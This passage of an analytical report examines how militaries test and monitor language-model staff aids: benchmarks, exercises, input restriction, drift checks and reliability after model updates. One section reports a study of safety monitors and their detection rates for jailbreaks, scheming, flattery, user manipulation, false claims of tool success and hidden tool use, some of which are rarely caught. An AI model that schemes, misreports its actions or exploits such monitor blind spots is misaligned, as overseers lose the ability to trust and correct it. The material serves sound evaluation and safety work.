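EdgeRunner AI, an American company, sells language models that run on a user's own computer without a network. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (*EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025) trained an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5 on four new test sets. Language models helped write the questions in three of the sets from military documents, and three Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience checked them. These sets cover infantry and other combat arms (180 questions), combat medicine (446) and general military knowledge (5,000). A former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth set, 142 questions on cyber operations, without AI help.

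The models answered in their own words, and another language model judged the answers. FitzGerald and colleagues withheld the questions and the absolute scores, publishing only each model's errors relative to GPT-5's. They compared the models at three reasoning-effort settings on each of the four sets. EdgeRunner's model was significantly better in three of these twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

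The paper describes this as parity, but the small sets could not have detected large differences. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, yet the comparison counted as a tie because its standard error was 56 points. The large set gives better evidence. With both models at the same setting on that set, EdgeRunner's model made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort and about 5.5% more at low effort, and both differences were significant.

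Relative errors also conceal how often the models fail, though the published uncertainty provides a clue. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of an error rate p on n questions, as a share of p, is:

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

For GPT-5 on the 5,000 general questions, the published standard error of 1.73% implies an error rate of about 40%. This estimate is rough because the paper does not state how it calculated its standard errors, and a similar calculation for EdgeRunner's model gives somewhat inconsistent results. Two models can be at parity while both are wrong too often for many uses.

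Two features of the test probably favour EdgeRunner's model. The company adapted the system that generated its training questions to write three of the four test sets, so the test questions may resemble the training questions in style, although FitzGerald and colleagues used different prompts for the tests and removed items that closely overlapped with the training questions. The source documents for the large set also came in roughly equal numbers from four areas (the Army, the Joint Staff, the wider department and logistics), and a unit's questions are unlikely to divide that way.

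If the brigade's officers often asked about doctrine, a similar set of questions could be used to measure the aid's failure rate on that class of question. The brigade would still need to run the test with the aid's usual instructions and document search. EdgeRunner's product lets users select documents for the model to consult, but the company tested its models on these questions without any system prompt.

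FitzGerald and colleagues also used six public tests to check whether military training had damaged the model's general abilities. In 18 comparisons with the original OpenAI model, they found one significant decline, in school mathematics at low reasoning effort. That decline may be due to chance, since 18 comparisons at the 5% level normally produce about one false alarm. Repeating a fixed test before and after an update is a good way to detect losses of performance caused by the update, and the questions don't need to match anyone's use.

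### Recommendations without correct answers

Some military questions have no answer for a tester to check. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, measures which actions models tend to recommend in international disputes. Postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three responses, such as doing nothing, threatening force or attacking. The researchers changed the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions.

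Of the seven models Jensen and colleagues tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These models are now old, so the rankings are of little use to a buyer today, but the researchers kept the full dataset private so that they could test newer models on it.

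A score on this benchmark describes a model's recommendations in scenarios that cover categories from academic research on international relations. It is not a pass rate or a failure rate, because escalation is sometimes the right advice. The researchers deliberately included country pairings that contradict current alliances. These would make little sense in a sample of real demands, but they help show whether models know the real alliances.

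Changing only the countries in a scenario makes the benchmark partly a designed experiment. If a model's advice changes when China replaces Britain and everything else stays the same, the difference must come from the country's name or from chance. An army could turn this into a test with clear failures by listing cases in which the country should make no difference, such as reporting the number of ships in a message.

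The number of questions makes the results look more precise than they are, because each scenario has about 166 questions on average. If answers within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 66,473 questions would give about as much information about a model's general tendency to escalate as 1,300 independent ones. Comparisons between countries are less affected because they use the same scenarios.

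A more recent benchmark, *WARBENCH* (2026), tested nine leading models on military decision-making. Earlier benchmarks of military reasoning had used historical wargames or strategy computer games such as StarCraft II. Closed commercial models consistently scored higher than open ones, which did much worse when the terrain was complicated or the two sides had very unequal forces. The results can be used to rank the nine models and to identify conditions that a buyer should test, but the scores could predict a staff's experience only if the staff's problems resembled the scenarios in kind and frequency.

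### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas, where real operators worked with the software being tested. The tools help battle managers produce courses of action, such as ways for a bomber to reach its target with the right support. They handle risk, fuel, timing and routes, and some may not use a language model. The results are still a useful comparison for anyone testing a staff aid, because reviewers had to judge proposed plans for problems with no single correct answer.

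The Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* reports that average decision time fell sevenfold at the first event, and that at the second, machines generated 30 times as many recommendations as people working alone. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour.

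In the third event, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that the best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for the people, who typically took about 19 minutes.

This compares the best machine results with typical human ones. If all seven teams' tools had a true validity rate of 90%, and reviewers judged 30 plans from each, the best team would have about a 76% chance of scoring 29 or 30. The 97% score is also stronger evidence if reviewers judged more plans. If 29 of 30 plans were valid, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of invalid plans would be about 15%. If 970 of 1,000 were valid, it would be about 4%. Neither calculation allows for several plans addressing the same problem.

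The 6,000 solutions cover only 20 problems, an average of 300 each, and more plans per problem do not necessarily make a better test. If 3% of the 300 plans for a problem were invalid, the commander would face nine bad options, and it would matter greatly whether one of them was ranked first. A validity rate for all plans does not show where the invalid ones rank. The two companies' systems did rank their recommendations, so testers could have scored the top one for each problem.

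DASH was valuable for development because operators could see faults and tell the programmers about them immediately. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools were "not perfect" but that, within two weeks, operators preferred them to their existing methods. This is good evidence that the tools were useful in those exercises. But the organisers chose the problems, so the proportion of valid plans could be different in a real campaign.

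Two events in 2026 extended the series. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event at which operators from both services assessed software from the earlier events on problems involving air, space and other domains. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports a later event in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers of that later event emphasised workload and speed of development, which matter for deciding whether to continue a project but do not measure how often a tool is wrong.

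### What each score supports

| Test | What its score describes | Ranking models | Detecting regressions | Finding faults | Estimating failures in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilBench | Exam questions and short language tasks | Only when gaps are large | Yes | By topic | No |
| EdgeRunner's sets | Questions about military documents and cyber operations | Yes on the 5,000-question set, weakly on the others | Yes | By subject | No, but could supply one class |
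| Critical Foreign Policy Decisions | Recommended actions in invented disputes | By tendency, not by quality | Yes, as changes in tendency | Yes, for country bias | No |
| *WARBENCH* | Military decision scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes, by type of scenario | No |
| DASH | Plans for staged battle problems | Weakly | Only if organisers repeat the same problems | Yes | No |

These tests could not estimate how often models fail in the field even if their scoring were perfect, because nobody has shown how their items relate to what staffs will ask. Models with better scores may still make fewer errors in use, just as people with better school results tend to perform better at work. An army could check this by comparing several models on both a benchmark and a sample of logged requests from one brigade. If the models ranked in the same order on both, the army could use the benchmark as a first filter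 for that kind of work. It would still need the logged sample to estimate the failure rate.

### The case for ignoring frequency

The best reason to use tests that do not sample from use is that an army can test its aid on stale reports, jammed radios and planted documents without forecasting how often each will occur in war. A random sample from a peacetime log might contain none of these cases. The tests give a failure rate for each condition, and these rates remain useful when the mix of conditions changes because testers can reweight them.

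These tests can also find rare, severe failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Suppose the aid swaps friendly and enemy positions in one demand in 10,000. At 200 demands a day, a brigade would see this error about once every 50 days. A tester who suspects that the aid confuses map symbols could find the error in an afternoon. One confirmed example could be enough to stop the army from fielding the aid, even without an estimate of how often the error occurs. Testers who search for failures also imitate an enemy, who will look for a false report that fools the aid instead of choosing one at random.

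People who use Adams's data to argue that rare faults do not matter are assuming that all failures are equally harmful. If swapping friendly and enemy positions does 1,000 times as much harm as a clumsy summary, then swaps in one of every 10,000 demands do ten times as much total harm as clumsy summaries in one of every 100. Swaps in one of every ten million demands would do a hundredth as much. Developers who have found 40 weaknesses therefore need at least a rough idea of how often each occurs to decide which to fix first, though an estimate within a factor of ten will often be enough.

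It is also hard to know when a search has found enough weaknesses. An army can make a rough estimate of the total by having two teams search separately. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 25, and ten appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 25 / 10, or 50, of which the teams have found 35. If only two appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 250. Both figures are probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to find.

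## Narrowing the use and watching the inputs after fielding

An army that cannot write a trustworthy profile for its staff aid can restrict what the aid accepts until the profile is manageable. It can also field the aid with a provisional profile, record what officers send, and use those records to correct the profile over time. The two approaches work well together because a narrow aid is easier to monitor than one that accepts any text.

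### Limiting what the aid accepts

Developers can make the aid accept only fixed report formats, replace the free prompt with a menu, search only a closed set of approved documents, and offer only named tasks. The full profile for the command post had 2,949,120 combinations. An aid with four tasks, three report formats, two retrieval states and one sensor feed with four possible states would have 96. At half a staff hour per row, the smaller profile would take 48 staff hours to write, and scoring 30 tests of each combination would take 480 hours.

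A menu also removes some of the variation in wording. In the earlier bridge example, the aid failed on 2% of questions written in full sentences but on 8% of the questions officers actually typed. If a button supplied the tested wording and officers still pasted in garbled radio messages 10% of the time, the failure rate would be 4.8%. Refusing the garbled messages would lower the rate to 2% of the remaining questions, but 10% of requests would get no answer.

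Such limits exclude only what software can recognise, and a program can check that a report follows the format but not that it is true. The brigade's original mix has two corrupted or planted reports for every 70 routine ones, and the wartime mix has 15 for every 30. If all the corrupted or planted reports pass the format check, the summary button will fail 2.1% of the time in the original mix and 14% of the time in the wartime mix.

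### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles use a similar restriction, called an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A driverless taxi might operate only in the mapped part of a city and not in snow.

Zhao notes that reliability assessment also needs probabilities for the routes, weather, traffic and driver behaviour inside the domain. For example, a vehicle might have one serious failure per million miles on dry roads and ten per million on wet ones, with both surfaces in its domain. It would average 1.9 serious failures per million miles in a city where 10% of its miles are wet and 5.5 in a city where half are wet, even though the permitted conditions are the same in both.

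The brigade's list of four classes of demand also doesn't show how often each occurs, so the aid's failure rate could be 4.1% or 13.6% depending on the mix. But if the list admits only classes on which the aid fails at most 5% of the time, the overall rate cannot exceed 5% under any mix, provided those class rates hold in the field. The army can make that claim without estimating the mix, although it has to test every permitted class.

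Even a narrow service needs an input profile to support more precise claims. Zhao describes a hypothetical customer-support system that reads a restricted account summary and policy documents, answers billing questions and cannot change an account. An assessor would still have to estimate how often each billing problem, language and retrieval condition occurs.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems has sections on task-based certification, in which testers approve a system one task at a time, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor intervenes when the system leaves its permitted limits. The guidebook does not cover staff aids, so a programme office would have to adapt both methods.

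### What a confined model gives up

A restricted aid refuses the most work when the staff most needs help. If the brigade's aid does not accept conflicting sensor reports, it will turn away 8% of demands under the original mix but 30% under the wartime one. It will also miss uses that nobody planned. Joint Base San Antonio, a US base in Texas, reported that when a user asked GenAI.mil's chatbot how it could help, the reply ranged from drafting documents to analysing satellite images and auditing computer code. A fixed list of uses would have left out sorting State Department cables, which Transportation Command's political adviser needed to do in the first days of the Iran war.

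American policy favours broad access. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), called for giving three million personnel at all classification levels direct access to leading models. It also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services. That order concerns limits set by vendors, so a commander could presumably still confine an aid to four tasks. However, the memorandum bases future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, and a programme that turned away 30% of demands would probably look worse on usage.

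Officers can also get around the limits. One could paste two conflicting reports into the document field and press "summarise", and the log would record an untested kind of request as a routine summary. Another could use a different tool, such as the models on GenAI.mil, which the Air Force's Personnel Center describes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* as a source of first, second and third opinions.

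In the wartime mix, a brigade sending 200 demands a day would have 60 about conflicting sensors. If officers took a third of those 60 to a general chatbot with the same 20% failure rate, they would receive four wrong answers a day that the aid's log would not record. Security rules make this harder for classified questions, because GenAI.mil's chatbots run on the unclassified network. Nobody appears to have measured how often staffs use this workaround. A "none of these" button that recorded what the officer wanted would at least help the army see which tasks to test next.

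### Comparing the log with the profile

Monitoring starts with a log that keeps the order and boundaries of each conversation. The log also records retrieval, sensor feeds and model version, which are needed to meet Voas's objection. Testers then sort a random sample into the demand classes and compare the counts with the assumed profile. They separately flag inputs unlike any they have tested, and finally recalculate the failure rate.

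The table shows one such check on a hypothetical sample of 200 conversations from the brigade.

| Demand class | Assumed share | Expected | Found | (Found − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 70% | 140 | 124 | 1.83 |
| Questions across several documents | 20% | 40 | 46 | 0.90 |
| Conflicting sensor reports | 8% | 16 | 22 | 2.25 |
| Reports with corrupted or planted content | 2% | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
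| Total | 100% | 200 | 200 | 8.98 |

The total is the chi-squared statistic. If the assumed shares were still correct, a total of 8.98 or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so the mix has probably changed. With the new shares of 62%, 23%, 11% and 4%, the estimated failure rate rises from 4.1% to 5.6%. That is still below the 6% requirement used earlier, but the sample is small. Even if the class failure rates are exactly right, the 95% upper bound is about 6.6%, so the army can no longer be confident that the aid meets the requirement.

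The 3% figure assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 200 came in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.1 between classes within each group, they would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The adjusted statistic would be about 4.7, which would be exceeded by chance alone 19% of the time, so the evidence of a change would be weak.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A brigade that tests its log every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but it raises the alarm threshold from 7.8 to 16.3, and the sample in the table would not trigger an alarm. Zhao therefore asks for monitoring rules that account for repeated decisions.

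Planted reports cause a more serious error because the people sorting the log may not recognise them. If they counted every planted report as a routine summary, a log from the wartime mix would seem to contain 45% routine summaries, 25% questions across documents and 30% conflicting reports. The check would detect a large change, but the new estimate of the failure rate would be 7.7% when the true rate was 13.6%.

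### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Sorting logged inputs into classes can hide an input that fits none of them, because it tends to be put in the nearest one. An out-of-distribution detector scores how far each input differs from a reference set and flags scores beyond a threshold. For a staff aid, the most useful reference set is the test items, because the assessor wants to know whether the test results apply to the new input.

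One common score is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the text. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's internal activity on an input lies from its usual range. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) showed in *AP-OOD* that averaging this activity over a text can hide what is unusual about it. For example, a text with words at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as a text with words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their method learns which parts of a text to weight most heavily.

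They tested the detector on a summarising model trained on BBC news, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar articles. It wrongly accepted 4.67% of texts from four other sources, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. It accepted no Reddit posts but 12.88% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are more like the BBC's. These errors matter because models trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary, as Hofmann and colleagues recount.

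The detector did much worse on translation from English to French. It accepted about 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, and the rate was 88% for legal texts and 94% for one set of news articles. A detector that flagged 5% of texts at random would accept 95%.

If four of the brigade's 200 daily demands are unfamiliar, a detector as good as the summary detector would catch nearly all of them, and one as weak as the translation detector would catch about one. Either would also raise about ten false alarms a day.

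Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied whether such detectors help a safety classifier find new kinds of misbehaviour by a language model. They trained the classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested it on seven types of failure absent from that set. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar, harmless conversations.

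| Type of failure | Caught by the classifier alone | Caught with perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
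| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, about 91% of which the classifier caught with or without the detectors. The row on false claims about tools is the most relevant to a staff aid. In those conversations, the model reported success after an operation returned an error, or responded as if a missing tool existed. A staff aid would make the same kind of mistake if it reported a successful database search when the search had failed. Perplexity works poorly here because only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them.

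The detectors also flagged harmless inputs that were unfamiliar. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference set cut this to 7.6%. An army that started to receive Persian messages could reduce the flags in the same way, but this would not make its aid any better at Persian. Feng and colleagues used only harmless Swahili conversations, so their experiment does not show whether the adjusted detector would still catch harmful ones.

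The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* is more optimistic, citing a study by Liu and colleagues in which language models detected unfamiliar input effectively without extra training. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of test cases, since Hofmann and colleagues found that a single method's miss rate ranged from 0% to about 95%. They consider it unclear how well results on particular datasets predict the ability to detect unfamiliar input in general.

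Most of the brigade's 41 failures per 1,000 demands occur on familiar inputs, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss them. It would also tend to miss good forgeries.

### Late and missing records

Some units will lose their connection and store their logs locally. If a brigade with 200 demands a day enters the wartime mix and reconnects after three weeks, the army will learn only then that about 570 of its 4,200 outputs probably failed, compared with the 172 expected under the old profile.

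The logs that arrive may be misleading, because units in heavy fighting are more likely to lose contact. If five of ten equally busy brigades were in a quiet sector with the original input mix, and the other five were cut off with the wartime mix, the available logs would imply a failure rate of 4.1%, while the average over all ten would be nearly 9%. An assessor should therefore report which units sent no data and calculate a range of possible failure rates for them, instead of assuming they resemble the others.

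The aid could run the drift check on the unit's own computer and warn the staff directly. Four class counts would also fit in a short radio message, but like any usage profile, they would need the same protection as the unit's plans. On a classified network, the developer might see only the results that security officers released.

Input monitoring also can't detect changes in the aid's failure rate within each class, so someone has to score outputs. If officers score ten random outputs a day and the overall failure rate doubles from 4.1% to 8.2%, they will need about 185 outputs, or nearly three weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level. Complaints arrive sooner but are selective, because officers report only the errors they notice.

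Some errors are discovered only later, such as when a patrol reaches a bridge. If a quarter of failures are found within a week, an assessor has to multiply last week's count by four to compare it with the eventual totals for earlier weeks. Without that adjustment, the latest week will look like an improvement even if the failure rate hasn't changed.

### When the model changes

A language model on a military platform may be replaced before it builds up a record. The Department of War's January memorandum requires a delivery schedule that allows the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the same rule.

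How often models are replaced is not public. GenAI.mil added ChatGPT and Grok nine months after its launch, but those came from new suppliers and were not new versions of a model already on the portal. If its three suppliers each released a model every three months and the department met its target, some model on the portal would change every month on average. At ten scored outputs a day, it would take 30 days without a failure to support a claim that just one of those models fails less than 1% of the time.

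Evidence from the old model still has some value. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much that evidence can support a replacement that people believe to be better. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses whichever prior assumptions consistent with those beliefs give the worst result.

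In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst expected failure probability is:

1 − c(1 − p)

The calculation assumes that, with probability c, the new system is only as good as the old one, and that otherwise it fails on every demand. For the brigade's aid, with p at 4.1% and c at 90%, this gives a failure probability of 13.7%. Even if the new model were certain to be no worse, the figure would be 4.1%, because the calculation doesn't allow for improvement.

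A few hundred tests of the new model can help a lot. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old aid's serious failure rate is at most 0.3%, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. The new model's highest expected failure rate consistent with these beliefs is 15.3% before testing and 0.32% after 300 tests without a serious failure. More such tests can't bring it below 0.3%, because the assessor hasn't said how likely the old aid's rate was to be lower than that. To claim a lower rate, the assessor would have to state more fully what the old aid's record shows.

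Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's estimate and its uncertainty as the starting point for the new system is an optimistic shortcut, even for an assessor certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is 0.1%. After its replacement passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives 0.0083%, while the worst case is 0.0138%. If the old system was poor, its replacement could be better but still mediocre. Such a replacement would pass more tests than the old system would have, so clean results rule it out more slowly than the shortcut assumes.

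Regulators already accept related arguments. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device as substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to keep safety at least equivalent. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended the analysis to claims such as "proven in use".

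These arguments are harder to apply to language models, because a new version can be better for one profile and worse for another. Suppose an update halves the aid's failure rate on routine summaries to 0.5% but raises it on conflicting sensor reports from 20% to 22%. The overall rate falls from 4.1% to 3.9% under the original mix but rises from 13.6% to 14.0% under the wartime mix. Zhao also cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

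The calculation also assumes that the new system works in the same environment as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues think the same mathematics applies when one system moves to an environment that the assessor believes is no more stressful. Engineers wrongly believed this when they reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. An assessor who moves a staff aid from exercises to war has little reason to be confident of it. As that confidence, c, falls towards zero, the worst expected failure rate rises towards 100%.

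An army could measure its confidence in an update by running the old and new models on the same demands. If, on 1,000 logged first messages, the old model alone failed on 14 and the new model alone failed on six, an assessor who began with no preference would be about 96% confident that the new model is no worse on that mix of demands. Scoring both sets of outputs would take 333 hours, or about four weeks for two officers, which is nearly all of the 30 days that the department allows between a model's release and its deployment.
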